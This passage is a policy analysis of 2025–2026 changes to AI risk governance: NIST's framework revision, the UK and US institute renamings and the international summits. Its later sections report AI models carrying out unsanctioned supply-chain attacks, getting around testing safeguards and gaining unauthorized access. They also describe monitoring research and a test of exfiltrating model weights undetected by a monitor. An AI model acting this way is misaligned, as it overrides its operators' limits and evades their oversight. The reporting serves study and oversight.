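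The free-speech argument has some basis in these entries, especially the one on information integrity. There NIST includes content that fails to separate fact from opinion or to acknowledge uncertainty, which a hostile official could interpret very broadly. But the entry also covers fabricated events, such as the one in the Pentagon picture, where the facts are not a matter of opinion. Defenders of free speech ought to share the worry about "homogenization", which means that models make what people read and see more uniform.

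The administration told NIST to revise the AI RMF but did not mention the profile. Taken literally, that instruction leaves all twelve of the profile's risks in place. But the profile's full title begins with the framework's name, and officials who objected to the word "misinformation" may well have meant the whole family of documents, or may not have checked what each one said. NIST wrote the profile under an order by President Biden that Trump rescinded in January 2025, so the administration could have withdrawn it at any time. NIST still listed the profile on its website in June 2026.

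### The changed research agreements

NIST began changing its vocabulary before the plan came out. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that the agency had sent members of its AI research consortium a new version of their cooperative research agreement, which sets out what outside scientists are to contribute. In the new version, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

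The earlier agreement had encouraged members to help find and fix models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. According to Knight, the new agreement dropped that passage, along with references to tools for authenticating content, tracking where it came from and labeling synthetic material. One working group was to develop tests to strengthen America's global position in AI. An anonymous researcher at a member organization feared that discriminatory algorithms would go unchecked.

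The free-speech argument is a weak reason for removing the work on content labels. Labeling a picture as AI-generated does not require an official to judge whether its message is true, and the picture stays up. Someone who fears official judgments of truth should therefore prefer labels to most other remedies. The removal looks more like an effort to clear out everything connected with misinformation than an attempt to protect speech.

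These changes took effect faster than the revision of the AI RMF because a research agreement does not need a public draft. They also affected the consortium's work, since the agreement no longer had a line inviting scientists to do research such as testing lending software for racial bias. Scientists could still do this work elsewhere.

### Ideological bias as a new risk

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to the House Science Committee's summary, it directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. A neutral model does not manipulate its answers in favor of what the order calls "ideological dogmas", such as DEI. Developers must not deliberately build partisan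 judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

Bias thus became a recognized risk again under another definition. Under NIST's 2023 AI RMF, a system is biased if it treats groups of people unfairly, whether or not anyone intended it. The order mainly targets developers who slant a model's answers on purpose. Software that rejects older job applicants more often than equally good younger ones is a standard case of bias under the AI RMF, but it falls outside the order unless it is a large language model that an agency is buying. The AI RMF offers little guidance on a chatbot that recites a political party's talking points, which is a standard case under the order. The definitions overlap, however, because the order counts discrimination by race or sex among the faults of DEI.

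The newly recognized risk of political bias is real. In May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study in which about 10,000 Americans judged the answers of 24 language models to 30 political questions. People saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the models, and Democrats as well as Republicans saw it. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, so developers can address it. The study measured perceived slant rather than error, and an accurate answer can also seem slanted. But a government that buys chatbots for millions of employees has good reason to care about both.

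The government also took up misinformation again, at least in Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI reported that they repeated inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. To produce that figure, officials had to decide which political statements were misleading. This was defensible because CAISI was testing for the influence of one foreign government, which is a narrower task than judging misinformation in general. The evaluation still shows that the administration never objected to official judgments of truth as such.

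### What critics replied

Critics mostly attacked the purchasing order, because government contracts depended on it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the government should not act as a ministry of truth for AI. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the leading AI companies that the order gave them a financial incentive to avoid answers that would upset the administration. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told TechCrunch that the order was intended as viewpoint discrimination. He noted that the government had just signed a contract for Grok, the xAI chatbot that had praised Hitler earlier that month.

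These critics argue that if naming misinformation invites officials to police opinion, as the administration says, then naming ideological bias does so more directly, because a company can lose federal contracts for failing the neutrality test but loses nothing by ignoring the AI RMF. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as keeping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", but nearly anyone could find a social agenda in a model they dislike.

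The administration can partly answer that the order governs only what agencies buy, and any customer may be choosy. The House Science Committee adds that developers may satisfy the neutrality requirement by releasing information about a model, such as its evaluations, so officials need not grade individual answers. The White House budget office took the same approach in its December 2025 guidance, asking vendors mainly for documents, including their usage policies and descriptions of their models. So far, the order has worked more like a disclosure rule than the censorship its critics feared. But its definition of neutrality would permit a stricter reading, and whoever holds office can choose between the two, which is the same danger the administration saw in the word "misinformation".

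The plan offers no new evidence that the deleted risks have shrunk. It cites no study of how often AI spreads false claims or discriminates, or of how much energy it uses. A defender can fairly reply that the free-speech argument concerns the harm done by putting misinformation on an official list, which may be too great whatever the size of the risk. But that claim also needs evidence, namely a case in which NIST's guidance led an official or a company to suppress lawful opinion, and the plan contains none. The purchasing order describes the Gemini pictures and a few similar incidents, but Google did not mention NIST when it explained what had gone wrong.

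There is also little sign that commercial pressure drove the deletions, except for climate. More than 10,000 people and organizations commented before the administration wrote the plan. CSET's list of the prominent requests that the administration granted includes support for open models, faster permits and limits on state regulation, but not deleting DEI or misinformation from NIST's guidance. Companies that sell AI abroad have some reason to prefer stable guidance that foreign customers recognize. The timing, the appeal to values and the lack of measurements all suggest that politics is the main explanation.

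### The revision by December 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a draft of a revised framework by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction. In January the House Science Committee restated the instruction and described follow-up work on several other recommendations, but reported no progress on this one. In June NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered version 1.0 for download. In 2023 NIST planned to hold a formal review by 2028, so the administration brought the work forward by up to three years.

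In January 2025, the framework's web page directed readers to a State Department guide on managing AI's risks to human rights (NIST, 2025). By June 2026, the page no longer mentioned the guide. NIST made this small change without announcing it or giving a reason, and the State Department may simply have stopped offering the guide.

The September 2026 order to write "super intelligence" (SI) has complicated the job a little. Dickey explains that it covers agencies' websites, reports and policy documents but does not require them to rewrite historical ones. Version 1.0 can therefore keep its name, while a new version would presumably become the SI Risk Management Framework. NIST has already adopted the new term elsewhere. By 30 September 2026, it had renamed a topic page from 2017, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the framework under its old title.

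Other work came out in the new vocabulary that November:

- On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on how organizations handle attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction. The AI Action Plan had prompted the work, and more than 400 people attended the workshop behind it in May.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on machine learning systems, with comments open until 18 December.
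- On 24 November, CAISI, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

General paralysis at NIST therefore cannot explain the delay. The agency's usual pace may explain part of it. According to the Resource Center's page on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, version 1.0 took 18 months and contributions from more than 240 organizations. NIST also released two drafts for public comment. By that standard, 16 months is not unusual for a full rewrite, but a full rewrite would normally have produced a draft by now. If NIST only had to delete references, the task should have taken weeks. NIST may be unsure how much the instruction covers, because one of the three targets is missing from the text and another overlaps with a subject that Congress requires. A public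 draft would also invite comments on both points.

The delay is hard to reconcile with another part of the plan, which attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". NIST is still building on the framework it has been told to change. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, manage the risks of AI.

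## The case for turning safety institutes toward security

In 2025 the British and American governments both took "safety" out of the names of their AI testing institutes. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The British minister promised that the institute's work would stay the same and the minister's American counterpart promised a break with the past, but neither promise was quite accurate.

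### The UK remit of 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the UK institute in November 2023 with a very wide brief. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised tests for "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The fuller plan, in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early evaluations. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the institute.)

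- *Dual-use capabilities*: help with cybercrime, chemical and biological science, weapons, persuasion and large-scale disinformation.
- *Societal impacts*: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and trust, and systemic discrimination.
- *System safety and security*: how easily someone can break a model's safeguards or steal the model.
- *Loss of control*: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

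Bias and discrimination therefore had a formal but modest place, as two of the six subjects in one of the four areas. DSIT also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

The idea of leaving bias to other bodies predates the government that acted on it. The *AI Safety Summit introduction*, which an earlier UK government wrote for the 2023 Bletchley Park meeting, argued that existing international and domestic processes could best address misinformation, bias and mass automation. That government gave this as a reason to keep all three off the summit agenda, but it still put two of them into the institute's remit.

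DSIT also let the institute adjust its activities within a single mission of minimizing surprise from rapid advances in AI. That mission suits risks such as a new AI ability to help design a virus, which would surprise the government. Bias fits it poorly because hardly anyone would be surprised by a hiring tool that prefers men.

### Kyle's case for the change

Labour won the July 2024 general election. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and quoted Kyle's assurance that its work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and in a written statement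 to Parliament.

Kyle's first argument was that the new name was more accurate. In the statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that the team's work did not center on free speech or deciding what counts as bias. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute from the start, agreed.

The institute's publications mostly support them. *Updates on AISI's work* indexes the AI Security Institute's posts since February 2024, and no title or summary from before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination. The institute's first technical post, in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, how well they act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. The index is a crude measure, since a post about testing methods could well include a test for bias, but a large bias program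 would probably appear in it.

The institute's work was not always about security, however. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. In September 2024 the institute also published a study of whether people want AI to behave like a human, which isn't a security question in any ordinary sense.

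The second argument was that others in government were dealing with bias. In the letter, Kyle (2025) cited his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that an AI system is fit to use.

Kyle also told Onwurah that the institute should concentrate on building up the scientific evidence about the most serious dangers. He said the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months. He put particular weight on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

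DSIT made this argument better in its 2023 plan than Kyle did in his letter. It noted that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university can test a chatbot for sexism using public tools, but it would find it much harder to test whether a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent, and few people would want it to publish the attempt. An institute with scarce staff should spend their time on the tests nobody else can do. In May 2024 the technical team had just over 30 researchers, so new work on bias could easily have delayed other work. Staffing has become a weaker reason as the institute has grown into what it calls the world's largest government team in its field.

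None of these arguments depends on bias being a small problem, and Kyle offered no evidence that it was. The rise in dangerous abilities is a good reason to hire more people to study them, and perhaps to postpone work on bias. Whether the institute could safely drop that work altogether depends on how well it would be done elsewhere.

Kyle gave even less evidence for his claim that the change met "public expectations", since he cited no survey. It is also unclear why he mentioned freedom of speech, which the 2023 plan did not cover. He may have meant misinformation. His phrase "deciding what counts as bias" resembles the Trump administration's complaint about officials who police opinion, although Kyle never accused his predecessors of censorship.

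### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of the government's AI institute, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Birtwistle said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the AI institute, and it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, citing scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK.

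The scandals are weaker evidence than they look. In the best-known ones, Australian and Dutch public agencies wrongly pursued people for debts because of government software much simpler than a frontier model. The institute would probably not have tested that software under either name. Checking it is a job for regulators or the agencies that buy it.

Birtwistle's question about the plan is harder to answer. When Meyer asked who would now monitor bias, the government did not reply before publication. Kyle's letter later named the two DSIT programs, but one supports people who develop remedies and the other concerns responsible adoption across the economy. As Kyle described them, neither involves testing the most advanced models for bias before release, a task the 2023 plan had given the institute.

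Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was concerned that if the government stops asking what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms will choose that data without democratic scrutiny.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, worried more about the quality of the security work than about bias. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the UK institute might examine the use of frontier models in defense, because such models have security holes and can leak sensitive training data. Khlaaf feared that piecemeal or superficial testing would clear these systems for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

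The government gave grounds for that last worry by announcing the renaming together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models, which the institute also tests, in public services. DSIT had partly anticipated the problem in 2023 by ruling out certificates of safety, so a company cannot properly present a test as official approval. The institute has also published unfavourable findings about its partners' models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the institute's own testing. These reports suggest that the institute can embarrass a partner, but they don't rule out quieter forms of influence, because its work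 with the companies is voluntary and a company could reduce the institute's access.

Meyer thought the change was political. The UK had just joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, and to Meyer the new mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. The timing fits this view, as does Kyle's tone in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok. Kyle contradicted this in his letter, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals, and the institute's later work contradicts it more thoroughly.

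### The UK institute's work since the renaming

The AI Security Institute published its priorities in May 2025 in *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Most of the institute's 2023 remit reappears there under new headings.

| Risk in the 2023 remit | Place in the 2025 agenda | Examples of work since the renaming |
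|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Cyber misuse, dual-use science | Simulated cyberattacks by GPT-5.5; a study of safeguards for open biological models |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | A test of self-replication; a study of whether models would sabotage safety research |
| Manipulation and psychological effects | Human influence | Experiments on persuasion; a paper on models that flatter their users |
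| Damage to democracy and trust | Human influence, societal resilience | A study of voters who ask chatbots about politics |
| Privacy harms | No separate domain | A joint exercise with other countries on agents that leak sensitive information |
| Bias and discrimination | None | None visible in the titles or summaries of its posts |

Criminal misuse is the main addition on the security side. The institute worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without triggering its internal controls. It put many rewordings of these requests to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test measures whether a model will help, but gives little evidence of whether that help would make anyone better at committing crimes. The institute planned to study this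 by comparing people who use AI with people who only search the internet. It also acknowledged that the early version of the test covered only text and single exchanges.

Work on loss of control grew. The autonomous systems team broke self-replication into smaller abilities and wrote 50 tasks to measure them. In one, an agent has to do a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without another AI noticing. By February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project had £27 million and was funding 60 outside research projects on making AI systems behave as intended.

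The AI Security Institute described monitoring as a priority in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. A system is "monitorable" to the extent that such a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make this possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

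This is the kind of work people meant by AI safety in 2023. It concerns systems that misbehave without a criminal or a foreign state behind them. The AI Security Institute kept doing this work under a name that hardly suggests it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, still described the institute's field as "AI safety and security research".

More surprisingly, the institute kept publishing research on social effects after it was renamed. The index labels one post from before the renaming as work on human influence, and at least four from after it. The later ones include a 2026 test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Some of this research may have begun under the old name. The institute also kept studying misinformation, whatever Kyle meant by leaving out freedom of speech. The study of voters examined whether chatbots misinform them.

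Societal resilience was a new area of work for the institute in 2025. The institute planned to collect data on how businesses and individuals use AI, and to model large-scale risks such as overreliance, labor market shocks, and instability caused by interacting AI agents. Its four areas in 2023 did not mention jobs. In February 2026, alongside a new government unit on the future of work, the institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common tasks. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the institute's work as preparation for rapid effects on society as well as national security.

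Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" was wrong mainly in ways that critics ought to welcome, because the institute took on more social research. The promise was nearly right about bias, but only because the institute had published so little on it before the government withdrew its commitment to that work. The agenda explains the omission of bias only indirectly, through its criteria. The institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is best placed to address. Discrimination can be widespread, but it probably meets the last criterion least well. The closest item in the agenda is a plan to find out whether AI deceives some groups of people more easily than others.

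The institute may also have moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, which would separate it from the department Kyle had made responsible for bias. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page listed it under the Cabinet Office by June 2026, while the institute's own website still named DSIT in December.

### The American renaming

The Biden administration's institute was responsible for understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced its transformation on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had spread "under the guise of national security" and promised these standards would no longer limit innovators.

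Lutnick did not identify a standard that had limited anyone. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and he did not argue that its voluntary advice had started to work like a rule.

The department's practical case was better. It wanted AI companies to have one government office to approach about testing, and it wanted that office to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Companies had been dealing with a young institution whose subject had no obvious limits, and with a shorter list they know what to expect. The department also wanted someone to examine foreign models, which Americans can download and which might contain hidden weaknesses.

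A comparison of the old work with the new task list shows what the department changed:

- *Kept*: voluntary guidelines, agreements with developers, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. CAISI also stayed within NIST.
- *Added*: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in foreign models, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, and helping the US dominate international standards.
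- *Missing*: fairness and the labeling of AI-generated content, which NIST had already dropped from its research consortium's agreement in March. The list does not name loss of control or effects on society either.

The word "demonstrable" could exclude loss of control until someone demonstrates it. Requiring demonstration is a defensible rule for spending public money, and new evidence can satisfy it, as the UK institute's 2026 incident with Mythos 5 arguably does. But a body restricted to demonstrated risks learns about new ones late. The department did write "such as", so CAISI has some freedom to go further.

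Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and global competitiveness. They were looking at different parts of the department's list, which kept the testing of dangerous abilities but added items that nearly all concern competition.

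A rough comparison of CAISI's publications suggests that its public work has moved toward measuring how far Chinese models trail the frontier. In November and December 2024, CAISI and the UK institute published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, and in July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI may be testing American models without publishing the results.

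That possibility is hard to check. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. Without the text, outsiders could not tell which risks the tests covered or what role CAISI played. NIST has been more open about the purpose of its other new testing effort. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the effort will grade models' performance in selected areas. CAISI has also continued its work on methods, including a draft it released for comment in November.

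The center has since changed its name again, following President Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". By 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was calling its partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute used the name in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), where it offered to help companies develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

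### Which risks lost a home

Both institutes dropped bias from their work. The British institute had listed it as a concern but done little about it, while NIST had at least included it in what it asked of outside scientists. Universities and charities can still test a model for bias once it is on sale, and the developer can often correct the problems they find. Early access therefore matters less for bias than for biological weapons, where a single release could do permanent damage. But outsiders have no duty to run these tests and no right to see a model before release, so the public depends on the developer's own checks and on outsiders who choose to test.

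In Britain, only the label for loss of control was dropped, and the institute now studies the risk more than before. The change went further in the US, because nobody at CAISI has a clear instruction to work on it under the department's list. American officials can still read what the British institute publishes, and the two institutes work together, but the British tests depend on cooperation from mostly American companies.

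The UK institute studies manipulation and misinformation regardless of who made the model. In the US, CAISI's task list covers them mainly as foreign influence, so it clearly includes a Chinese chatbot that manipulates American users but has no obvious place for an American chatbot that does the same.

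## The case for putting opportunity before safety at the Paris summit

Three days before Peter Kyle announced the UK institute's new name, the British and American governments declined to sign the final statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in a series of international AI meetings, and its hosts gave far more of the program to AI's benefits than earlier hosts had. A summit agenda is the loosest kind of risk list because nobody has to test or manage the risks on it, but governments use it to signal which dangers they want to discuss with one another.

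### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, joined the EU in declaring that such models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm if people misused them or if the models failed to act as intended. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation, bias and privacy. Governments at the summit backed a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

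South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders there named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, so the agenda had started to widen before France took over. Sixteen companies also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris meeting.

### The Paris program and statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French organizers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

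The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without a few companies dominating the market, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better international coordination. It commends the safety work done at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the companies' voluntary promises. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, but it promises to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The signatory governments, which critics accused of abandoning safety, thus kept misinformation on their list. Five months later, the White House told NIST to delete it.

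Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the summit statement, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries and the same two bodies. More countries may have signed after the first lists appeared. China was among the signatories. Signing created no legal duty, and EU officials had processed the text as a non-binding instrument the week before, in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

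The investment announcements attracted more attention than the summit's statement. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission presented InvestAI, a €200 billion program described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*. A group of founding members also launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*, it was meant to connect public and private projects and narrow the gap between countries with and without access to AI. The statement's signatories welcomed a plan to track AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

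*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that severe risks were discussed mostly at side events, some of which focused on loss of human control. Bengio's group had published the first full edition of its report on 29 January, in time for the summit. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the report, which covered both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The leaders' conclusions did not give it comparable prominence.

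### The organizers' case

The French case rested partly on including more countries. Only 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit, while people from over 100 came to Paris. Many of those countries' governments worried most about having no computing power, no models in their own languages and no share of the profits. A program limited to catastrophic risks from models built by a handful of American and Chinese companies would have given them little to do.

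The organizers could also point to effects that were already visible, such as electricity use, changes in jobs and the market power of a few companies. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the summit had achieved something here. They wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the debate about making AI itself sustainable had entered international politics and was "there to stay". They were much less impressed by the investment promises.

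The other motive was competitiveness. French organizers hoped the summit would bring investment to Europe's AI companies and make the region a credible contender against the US and China, according to the Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron used the phrase "plug, baby, plug" to contrast France's nuclear power with American fossil fuels. This helps explain why energy was so prominent at the summit, since it was both an environmental concern and a selling point for France.

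Wider participation, present harms and sustainability are good reasons to add subjects to an agenda, but not to discuss catastrophic risks less. Only competitiveness comes close to being a reason for that, since a host courting investors has some incentive not to dwell on disasters. The best defense is that leaders meet for two days and can agree on only so much, so each added subject leaves less room for the others, but a paragraph on severe risks would have taken very little of their time.

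### Vance's case

US Vice President JD Vance made a different argument. He told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He argued that governments had to choose a focus and that this was the time to build, though he did not dismiss every safety concern.

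Vance said the US would keep its AI the "gold standard" and be other countries' preferred partner, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) includes both of these points. His other two main points were that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and that the administration would pursue growth that benefited workers.

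US Vice President JD Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. This suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford lawyers and test teams that a start-up cannot. But it does not show that any given rule is unnecessary, since a rule that benefits a company can also prevent harm.

Vance's complaint about content moderation anticipated the administration's case against the word "misinformation" in NIST's guidance. He called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", Deseret News (2025) reported, and distinguished protecting children online from stopping adults reading an opinion that a government considers false. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praises his speech as a rejection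 of European-style precautionary regulation.

Macron and Vance both wanted more optimism about AI, but Macron wanted it together with international cooperation, environmental goals and work on information integrity. Vance was attacking much of that too, so Paris was not a single turn away from safety.

### Two refusals to sign

Vance's speech is the closest the US came to explaining why it refused to sign the statement, though he did not go through the text line by line. Judging by it, the US objected to the statement's general direction. The statement regulated nobody, but its themes of inclusion, sustainability, international governance and information integrity were largely things the new administration opposed.

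The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but its spokesperson said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The UK signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so the environmental language was evidently not the obstacle. The government also denied that it was following Washington.

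If both explanations are sincere, France could hardly have satisfied both governments with one text, because the US wanted less international governance and the UK wanted it spelled out. There is reason to doubt the British explanation, since the UK had good reason to stay on good terms with the new administration, and a government that finds a text too weak usually signs it and asks for more. But the complaint about national security matches what Kyle did with the institute that week. The UK also joined a much more detailed declaration on AI security in November 2026, though under a different prime minister.

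### The critics and their critics

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted the next summit to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on jobs. The security risks he listed were misuse by non-state groups, for example to make biological or chemical weapons, and powerful systems acting on their own. He welcomed companies' voluntary plans but thought they were insufficient, and said governments should enforce openness about them and help outside evaluators measure the risks. He considered this urgent because he thought AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027.

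The first of those subjects, a call for democracies to control the supply of chips, is more about geopolitics than safety, and it also suits an American developer with Chinese competitors. The other two are stronger criticisms. The effect on jobs was a theme of the Paris summit, so Amodei's complaint there was about urgency.

Bengio was also disappointed. He valued the discussions of health and the environment but thought leaders had not taken the risks of frontier models seriously enough, given scientific evidence that they might arrive soon. CSIS noted that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it found extremely vague and unambitious. CSIS links the disappointment to frontier models having become far more capable since Bletchley while leaders talked less about guardrails.

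Others thought that safety had been getting too much attention. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric centered on existential threats. More than 100 unions and civil society groups had made a similar complaint in 2023, writing that the Bletchley summit marginalized the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Their letter called Bletchley a missed opportunity. Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues used the same phrase in labeling their article on Paris, although they preferred that summit's themes.

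The shared phrase reflects weaknesses in both meetings, but the two complaints are compatible. Misuse of a future model and discrimination by a present one are both worth a government's time. They compete only for space on a program, which the host allocates, and a risk left off the program is no less real. The UK used the space for severe risks in 2023 and left out bias, misinformation and mass automation. France added work, energy and market power and left severe risks to the side events.

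### From New Delhi to the return of safety

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The organizers grouped the program under people, planet and progress, and made "safe and trusted AI" the subject of one of seven working groups. The US and China both endorsed the closing declaration, which was general and voluntary. The US had refused to sign the Paris declaration, and its delegation in New Delhi still rejected global governance of AI.

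Safety returned to the top of the international agenda that September, after a run of incidents. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories cited capable AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work on a possible international institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

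Two days later the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks.

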